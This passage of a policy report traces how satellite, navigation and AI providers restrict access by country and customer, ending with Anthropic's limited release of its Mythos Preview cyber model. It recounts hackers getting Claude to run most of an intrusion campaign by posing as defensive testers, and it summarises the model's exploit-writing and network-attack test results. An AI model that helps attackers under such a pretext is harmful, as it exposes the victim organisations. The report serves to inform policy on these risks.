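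The restriction did not keep Iran from seeing American bases. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, and several outlets reported that Iran got imagery from China and targeting data from Russia. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with satellite images. Iran also published its own pictures of the damage. *Washington Post* reporters checked them against older Planet images and free European ones, and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites. Others bought pictures from Airbus in France for a few hundred dollars each. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, told CJR that a two-week delay already dealt with the risk that the images would be used for targeting. He guessed that the indefinite restriction had more to do with embarrassment over what the images had revealed.

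SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored the Middle East imagery it had halted indefinitely. But by November limits covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places with no official American military presence, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report. Companies were still limiting images at the US government's request in early December, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), another summary of the *Times*' reporting. The government is these companies' main customer, which makes its requests hard to refuse. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, starting with companies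 that regularly supply the government.

An informal request gives a government more freedom than an order. Before a shutter-control order, a cabinet secretary has to find that national interests require it, and the restriction is supposed to cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. The 2020 rule exempts Tier 1 operators from these orders. A request needs no finding, can cover half a region for months, and can go to exempted companies too. NOAA gave up much of its legal power over imagery in 2020, but the government could still get most of what it wanted from companies that depended on its contracts. US officials also made informal requests of AI companies later in 2026.

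Other governments can also approach the companies directly. In May 2024 Ukraine announced that several satellite companies, which it did not name, had agreed to limit the distribution of images of its territory because Russia might exploit them. The agreements gave Ukraine some of what Brazil and Argentina had wanted from a treaty, but covered only the companies that agreed to them.

### Starlink near Crimea

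Ukraine's armed forces came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Later that year Ukraine sent explosive drone boats, guided over Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The boats lost their connection near the coast. According to Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, coverage near Crimea had not been on, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Isaacson had first written that Musk ordered engineers to switch off coverage there, but he corrected this in September 2023.

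Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war and in escalating the conflict. This was a foreign policy judgement about how Russia might respond, and the owner of a company made it during a battle. He has also said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from offering service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have switched it on if the president had told him to. If so, the US government could have overruled him but did not, and Ukraine's best remedy was to appeal to Washington. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX to provide Starlink to Ukraine, which gave the US government more say over the service but gave Ukraine no control.

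SpaceX ran a continuous service and could decide where the service worked, much as an AI company can with a hosted model. Unlike Space Imaging in 2001, it did not need to find another buyer or wait for a request.

### The rivals

States that feared refusal sometimes built their own systems, and navigation is the clearest example. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast a civilian signal that any receiver can use without permission. The United States therefore cannot refuse a single foreign user, as it could with an export licence, but it can jam the signal in a region or degrade it for everyone. Until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which could cause position errors of about 100 metres, while its own forces used a more accurate encrypted signal.

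The European Union decided in 2002 to build Galileo, a navigation system under civilian control, so that Europe would not depend on a foreign military. American officials had lobbied against it, partly because an enemy might use Galileo's signals in a war. The dispute was settled in 2004, when the Europeans accepted a signal design that let the United States jam Galileo's open service locally without disrupting the American military signal. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than 14 years after the decision.

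China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, but the Europeans kept it out of the most sensitive work, and China concentrated on its own system, BeiDou. A retired Chinese officer later traced BeiDou to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when, he said, the military lost track of two missiles because GPS failed. No public evidence shows that the United States interfered with the signal, but the suspicion alone could justify the expense of a separate system. China launched the first BeiDou satellites in 2000 and completed global coverage in 2020.

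France approved its SPOT imaging satellite program in 1978 out of both fear of refusal and commercial ambition. A few years earlier, the United States had agreed to launch two Franco-German communications satellites only if their owners did not use them commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which carried SPOT 1 into orbit in February 1986. France had argued in 1974 that nobody should publish satellite information about a country without that country's consent, but it now sold black-and-white images of other countries with three times the detail of Landsat's.

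India developed its own imaging satellites more for development and self-reliance than in response to any particular refusal. It had received Landsat data at its own ground station since 1979, but wanted satellites designed for its crops, water and forests. A Soviet rocket launched the first operational one, IRS-1A, in 1988. By 1996 India had the sharpest civilian imaging satellite in the world, and an American company was selling its images. This served a non-aligned state better than a guarantee of access would have, because India now had something other countries wanted to buy.

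The new systems also changed American policy. The 1994 directive used SPOT as a benchmark for what American companies could sell, and the 2020 rule exempted any satellite with a close enough foreign competitor. Smaller countries also benefited, because they could buy from France, India or later China without building their own systems. They still depended on a supplier, but no single government could cut them all off.

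AI customers may have to wait for a similar choice, or it may not last. Europe could spend 14 years on Galileo because a navigation signal remains useful for decades. National AI programmes share Galileo's motive, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Delays also work differently for satellite images and AI models. A company can safely release a picture of an airbase two weeks later, because the picture loses most of its value to an attacker once the aircraft have moved, but a model that finds software flaws remains useful to attackers until defenders have fixed the flaws it can find.

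## Company rules on countries and customers before Mythos, 2019 to March 2026

OpenAI also relied on delay when it first withheld a language model for fear of misuse. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to fabricate news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the second size in May, the third in August and the largest in November. Over the next seven years, AI companies moved from deciding when to release a model to deciding which countries, owners and government agencies could use it.

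### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to researchers at four American institutions before releasing them publicly. The researchers studied whether readers believed the model's text, how extremists might use the model, how to detect its output and what biases it had. Each partner signed a non-commercial agreement, used the model through a secure interface, or both. The arrangement resembled a small access programme, but it created no lasting difference in access between countries, because anyone in the world could download the full model by the end of 2019.

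While it delayed the full release of GPT-2, OpenAI watched public forums and found people discussing misuse, but none who seemed able to carry it out. It admitted that it could not see what states or skilled criminals were doing. Meanwhile, a student in Munich rebuilt GPT-2 and decided not to publish it, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that GPT-2 could be replicated. It is unclear from the record whether the delay prevented some harm or the fears were exaggerated.

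No company has solved the problem of how to choose early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them, partly because researchers who depend on a company for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers were asking the wrong question. They had been debating which information to publish, such as code or weights, when they could let people use a model without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access, as he defined it, needs two kinds of control:

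- **Use controls** govern who can use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model, for example by leaving medical text out of its training data, or into the procedure, by vetting users and turning away anyone who wants a diagnosis.
- **Modification and reproduction controls** stop users from removing the use controls. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer prevented, so the simplest control is to keep the weights.

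Shevlane mainly argued that withholding some of the information about a dual-use technology does not separate good uses from bad ones, because a user either knows too little to operate it or knows enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers had released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Once users found substitute code online, they could use the chatbot without restriction. Published information is also easy to pass on and impossible to take back. For these reasons, Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access. His early example was its successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI hosted from 2020. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

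Hosting protects a model only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in the developer. He replied that publishing a model lets each user use it freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He said governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and suggested a central organisation that would host models from many developers and apply common standards. He also noted that a developer could refuse governments that wanted AI for political repression, though this would make the developer a judge of governments. His answer to the complaint depends on outside oversight, which still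 did not exist when companies began to exclude whole countries.

### From supported countries to forbidden owners

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of the countries and territories where they offer their services. A place missing from the list is unsupported, and the company does not have to say why. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran among the countries whose companies could not use Anthropic's commercial services. American sanctions explain some of the omissions, but no US law required an AI company to refuse ordinary customers in China.

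For a time companies enforced the lists loosely, and many developers in China reached OpenAI's models through intermediaries or software that disguised their location. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed them to say it would block traffic from unsupported places starting on 9 July. Chinese AI companies quickly offered discounts and help to customers who had to switch. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, continued to serve eligible business customers in China, so a Chinese firm's access depended partly on which American company it bought from.

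Location is also a poor test of who controls a customer, since a Chinese company can open a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) closed this route. Anthropic now refuses any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

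Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns all of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a payments firm in Nairobi. Anthropic serves Kenya, but it would refuse the payments firm because the Shenzhen company indirectly owns 60% of it. If the holding company cut its stake to 45%, the firm would fall below the numerical threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it under the broader wording about control. The rule also covers American firms. As worded, it would exclude Riot Games, a Los Angeles video game company wholly owned by China's Tencent.

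Anthropic gave three main reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers want. Subsidiaries of these companies could use Anthropic's models to build products that end up serving the military. They could also train competing models on the models' answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI had introduced its own block the year before, so the new part of Anthropic's policy was the ownership test. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) nevertheless called the policy the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. An Anthropic executive estimated that it would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

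This was in effect a foreign policy decision, and Anthropic was fairly open about that. It said in the announcement that responsible AI companies should ensure that the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests". The argument about legal compulsion is reasonable, but it applies to all of a country's companies, so a Chinese-owned hospital group loses access along with a weapons maker. There was also no licence that a refused customer could apply for.

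A few weeks later, on 29 September, the US government adopted a similar test when BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. That November, it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. China could bargain with the US government over the export rule, but it had nothing comparable to offer Anthropic.

Rules about countries and owners stop companies that buy openly more reliably than they stop spies. In September 2025, the month of the new rule, Anthropic detected a campaign in which hackers used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, although China was off its list of supported countries throughout. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding flaws to sorting stolen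 data, and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

### Intelligence agencies and the dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also allowed the governments it was willing to serve some uses of its models but not others. In 2024, when it made two Claude models available to the US intelligence community through Amazon's cloud, it announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies", which it did not name. They could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for instance to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons still applied. Anthropic also reported that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tested a new Claude model before its release and shared the results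 with its American counterpart, so an allied government was already getting access before the public.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later loosened its terms for national security work but still barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The surveillance limit did not protect foreigners.

The dispute began over who should set these limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising an appeals court's account, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's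 products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that Congress and the courts decide what the military can lawfully do, so a supplier that adds its own limits is making defence policy without having been elected. Commanders also need to know that a supplier will not cut off their software because it objects to an operation. But private companies can decline to sell to the government. Surveillance law may also lag behind what AI makes possible, so a promise to do only what is lawful may offer little protection.

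The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the government went beyond ending a contract and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers, and the courts reached different results.

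In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March, citing a complaint in the department's own records about Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". In August she ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech and denied it due process, according to MeriTalk. But she also called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

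In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law and bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. The majority found that the Pentagon had good reason to consider continued use of Claude a security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

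Under these rulings, an American AI company can refuse its own government's terms, and the government can stop using the company's products and make its contractors do the same on military work. The government cannot punish the company for public criticism or order a general boycott. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, so Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the department of AI for long. But the refusal showed that Anthropic would accept a large commercial loss to keep a limit on how its models were used. A foreign government that objected to Anthropic's terms would have far less to threaten it with than the Pentagon did.

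### The government's own map

The US government had tried to draw its own lines between countries a year earlier. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule controlled both advanced chips and model weights, and sorted the world into three groups:

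| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan, France and Taiwan | Mostly free of licensing, if buyers certified compliance | Allowed without a licence, under security conditions |
| Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Mexico | Small orders exempt, larger ones capped by country | Licence needed, which officials would normally refuse |
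| Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, and Macau | Existing strict controls continued | Licence needed, which officials would normally refuse |

The cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances, and individual data centres could qualify for more chips by passing a security review. As in Anthropic's later rule, officials considered where a company's ultimate parent had its headquarters as well as the company's own address, so a Paris subsidiary of an Indian firm did not count as French.

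The control on weights was the first of its kind, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It covered models with unpublished weights that were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Officials used computing power as a stand-in for capability because research had shown that, for a given model design, more computing power in training is associated with better performance. They chose a strict licensing policy because a hostile group that obtained the weights once could copy them and use the model indefinitely. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It exempted foreign employees of companies from the United States and favoured countries from the rule on deemed exports, so an Indian engineer could continue to work on an American laboratory's model.

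Officials exempted open-weight models, judging that their benefits to small firms and researchers outweighed their risks for the time being. They also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, since there would be little reason to steal it. This second exemption resembled the satellite rule of 2020, under which a restriction lapsed once buyers could get an equivalent elsewhere. The threshold for AI would have risen each time someone released a better open-weight model.

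The rule imposed no new restrictions on hosted access. A bank in Mexico could still send questions to the most advanced American model, even though a Mexican company could not normally hold its weights. Companies would still have decided who could use their models, so countries in the middle group would have depended on them as well as on the American government, which would have decided which countries could hold the weights.

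The middle group included close US partners. The favoured list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, which belong to NATO. On the day the rule was announced, the European Commission objected that it treated EU members differently, and argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland also protested. The EU's single market let Polish companies buy goods freely from Germany, but the American rule treated the two countries' data centres differently.

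The Trump administration announced the rule's end on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. It took longer to remove the rule's text, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) still showed the list of favoured countries in late July.

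The rule was never enforced, so its effects on the spread of AI remain unknown. Like the encryption rules for banks, it was public, so governments that objected knew whom to lobby. But publishing the ranking also openly insulted the countries ranked low. After the rule was rescinded, companies' own rules mostly determined which foreigners could use American models, until the Commerce Department intervened against Anthropic in June 2026.

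### Earlier access for defenders

As models became better at hacking, country lists became less useful for identifying dangerous customers. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Asymmetry by Design* proposed "differential access", which means arranging who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk tools, offer more dangerous capabilities only to vetted users, and deny the most dangerous to almost everyone while still helping some trusted defenders.

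Giving defenders early access works only if they use the head start. If a hospital learns of a flaw a month before attackers do but takes three months to install the fix, early access helps it little. Someone must also decide who counts as a defender. Large software companies are easy to identify and can protect many users at once by fixing their products, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no contact at the company that controls the model.

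The Chinese campaign of 2025 showed why developers wanted to vet people as well as screen requests. The hackers had told Claude that they were doing defensive security testing. A real tester might give the same instructions, so a developer cannot tell from the words alone who is asking. The technology was also becoming cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. The best models 18 months earlier had made almost no progress on it.

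OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for whole teams, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work.

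Ordinary customers could still use GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI's automated checks might interrupt work that looked like hacking. People doing legitimate security work were less likely to be interrupted if they verified their identity. An identity check cannot prove good intentions, but it gives the company someone to hold responsible. Two months later, under Project Glasswing, vetting determined whether an organisation could use Mythos at all.

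## Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos, April to early June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a group of organisations that could use it, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes its skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. These gains made it better at both repairing and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic could not sell the defensive skill without the offensive one. In May Anthropic admitted that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to block harmful requests to a model like this.

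### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit that uses it to crash the program or take control. Carlini and colleagues tested how well models could write exploits for Firefox, using known flaws in the part of the browser that runs websites' code. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called the ability to write exploits one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

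To look for new flaws, the team gave the model a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, with a short request to find a security flaw. The model read the code, looked for possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and wrote a report. Each copy worked on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. The runs found several dozen problems and a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered a connection.

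Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. Choosing who could use the model therefore mattered more than it would for an ordinary hacking tool, because someone with access could attack without expertise.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the task in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say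 whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on the size of the jump in cyber capabilities. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

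Epoch AI was much less sure of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to spend on the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the same amount of searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered.

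A fairly good argument for the restriction is that attackers need exploits, and Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at developing them. Defenders without access could still find many flaws using a publicly sold model. But checking that model's false alarms takes experts' time, so small agencies with few experts probably lost the most by not having Mythos.

### From 50 organisations to 200

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners at the launch. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. All are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which the announcement did not name, because they built or maintained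 critical software. It gave $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software.

Anthropic chose organisations by the importance of their software. This criterion did not mention nationality, but it favoured American companies because they make much of the software used worldwide. In the same announcement, Anthropic also stated a national aim, writing that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

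The US government wanted a say in access to Mythos from the beginning. Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with officials before the launch. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House while the administration was seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

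Later that month Anthropic proposed to give Mythos access to about 70 more organisations, and the White House objected. An official who asked not to be named described the objection to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the expansion would have brought the total to about 120, and officials were worried about security and computing capacity. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and said the company was discussing additional members with the government.

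Because Anthropic did not yet need a licence, the White House's objection resembled the informal requests that satellite companies received during the Iran war. It appears to have delayed the expansion by about a month. On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 new organisations, more than twice as many as it had proposed in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that this followed several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It is not public whether officials approved individual organisations, secured conditions or stopped objecting.

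The new members were based in more than 15 countries, which Anthropic did not name. They included suppliers of power, water, health care, communications and hardware, and many maintained software that governments and other organisations depended on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not publish those requirements, but their purpose is fairly clear, since an intruder who broke into a partner's systems might gain both access to the model and a list of unfixed flaws.

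Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Fewer than twenty countries have that many inhabitants, so a software vendor with customers around the world could reach the figure more easily than a national electricity company in Ghana or Portugal, which could not reach it through its own customers. The figure described most partners and was not a minimum, so smaller organisations may have been accepted, but it shows what sort of applicant Anthropic was looking for.

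By mid-June, roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, had access to Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). One of them was Dragos, an American company that protects industrial control systems.

### Which governments got in

Britain's AI Security Institute had access to the model for testing, probably partly because it had tested Anthropic's models since 2024. A government can learn how dangerous a model is by testing it, but testing does not fix the flaws in that country's hospitals.

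The European Union waited longer for access. On 11 May the European Commission said its talks with Anthropic were at a different stage from its talks with OpenAI, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Shopifreaks' *OpenAI offers EU access to its new GPT-5.5-Cyber cybersecurity model* (2026) reported that the Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times without discussing access to Anthropic's models. The EU had an AI law and an office to enforce it, but its regulators could examine the most capable models only if the companies volunteered them, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out.

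Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU lost access within days, when the US government issued its directive of 12 June. Constantin reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off. Governments outside the US alliance system, including India's, also wanted access.

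Chatham House wrote in July that Anthropic's engineers were "reportedly" helping the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and is part of the Pentagon, which was then trying to remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. Chatham House did not confirm the report or say when the work began or which adversaries it targeted. If the report is true, Anthropic was offering foreign organisations the model for defence while helping its own government attack with it. Foreign governments already had reason to be wary of using a hosted model to examine their own networks, and this would give them another.

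### OpenAI's offer to Europe

OpenAI used the EU's wait to promote its own model. On 11 May it offered the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model that European businesses and governments would both be able to use. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, made the offer in a letter to the Commission as part of an "EU Cyber Action Plan", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026). LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, observed that competitors were presenting themselves as alternatives while the EU was still unsure it would get the models it wanted.

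Having a second supplier gave the EU some bargaining power, but GPT-5.5 was not a full substitute for Mythos Preview. It was well behind at writing exploits on Epoch AI's index. Both companies also answered to the US government, which could order them to cut off the EU's access to both models at once.

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June. The new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Epoch AI considers the test nearly saturated, so the four-point gap is weak evidence that the new version is more skilled.

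On the same day, OpenAI introduced the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, under which vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers. A company applies through a form, and if OpenAI thinks its work is a good fit, the two build a product together, including its safeguards. In one version, the security company's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives only the results. A bank that OpenAI had never vetted could therefore benefit from the model by hiring a partner. The partner would then choose whom to protect, and which countries' banks it served would depend on its own prices and sanctions rules.

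### The programme beside an export control

Project Glasswing had most of the parts of an export control, but outsiders could see few of them.

| Part | US export control | Project Glasswing, April to early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List | Published list of items with technical specifications | One model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic published test results but no threshold for restricting a model |
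| Licensing authority | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Anthropic, after talks with the US government. The government's part in choosing members is **not public** |
| End-user check | Published Entity List, plus the buyer's stated purpose | Importance of the applicant's software. Security requirements are **not public** |
| Conditions | Limits on use and on passing the item on | Defensive work, and sharing lessons where possible. Full contract terms are **not public** |
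| Monitoring | Mostly records that companies keep and show on request | Hosting makes continuous monitoring possible. What the hosts record is **not public** |
| Penalty | Denial orders, and prosecution for serious violations | Loss of access. Any other contractual penalty is **not public** |
| Appeal | To a senior Commerce Department official, with little court review | No published procedure |

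Anthropic had more control over monitoring, because partners used the model through Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services and never had the weights.

The lack of a public threshold is probably a bigger problem for a refused applicant than the lack of an appeal. A satellite company can argue that its images are no sharper than a foreign competitor's, because the American rule makes that the test. But an organisation that Anthropic refused had never seen the company's full standard, so it could not show that Anthropic had misapplied it.

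### A bank in Jakarta applies

Suppose that a bank in Jakarta wanted Mythos Preview in early June. Indonesia was missing from the 1998 list of countries whose banks could buy strong American encryption, and since Anthropic did not name the countries in its June expansion, the bank could not tell whether Indonesia was among them. Its route through the company would have gone roughly like this:

1. **Finding a way to apply.** Anthropic invited maintainers of open-source software to apply through a separate scheme, but its announcements gave a bank no form for Mythos. The bank would have had to write to the company and hope for an answer. How Anthropic found its other partners is not public.
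2. **Showing that it matters.** The bank would have had to argue that an attack on its code could be catastrophic. If it had 20 million customers, it would have fallen well short of Anthropic's figure for most partners, unless other banks also relied on its software.
3. **Passing the security check.** The requirements are not public, so the bank could not have prepared for them or estimated what they would cost.
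4. **Waiting for Washington.** Anthropic was consulting the US government about the expansion. Whether officials would have seen the bank's name, or could have rejected it, is not public.
5. **Getting an answer.** Anthropic published no deadline and no duty to give reasons. If it had said yes, the bank could have drawn on free credits at first and later paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million that it produced.

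The bank could meanwhile have applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some safety blocks on the company's public models for vetted defenders. Reclaim Security, a participant, says the programme is free and that Anthropic sets the scope of each organisation's access. Some uses, such as developing ransomware, remain blocked for everyone. In June Anthropic said it intended to offer Mythos-class abilities through the programme too, and in October it began accepting applications for three levels of access.

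In early June, Anthropic did not need a Commerce Department licence to serve the bank. The department had not yet restricted the model, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long treated cloud services as outside its authority. A licence would not have helped the bank, because no official could order Anthropic to serve it.

If the department had already required a licence, Anthropic would have applied for it as the exporter. Officials would have checked whether the bank was on the Entity List and asked what it wanted the model for. They could then have approved the sale, with or without conditions, or refused it, and Anthropic could have appealed a refusal within the department. US law keeps individual applications confidential, so this process would not have been fully transparent either. But the bank could have read the regulations, and Indonesia's embassy would have known which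 department to call.

A licence would not have entitled the bank to the model, because it would have allowed Anthropic to sell without requiring it to. State control would have given the bank clearer rules, but either the government or Anthropic could then have refused it access.

### What outsiders gain from partners' fixes

Anthropic's main answer to organisations it left out was that they would benefit anyway, because fixing widely used software protects billions of people and the many organisations that rely on it. According to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May.

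Some software fixes found with Mythos clearly reach people who have no access to the model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anyone in Jakarta who updated Firefox got those fixes for free. A later release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

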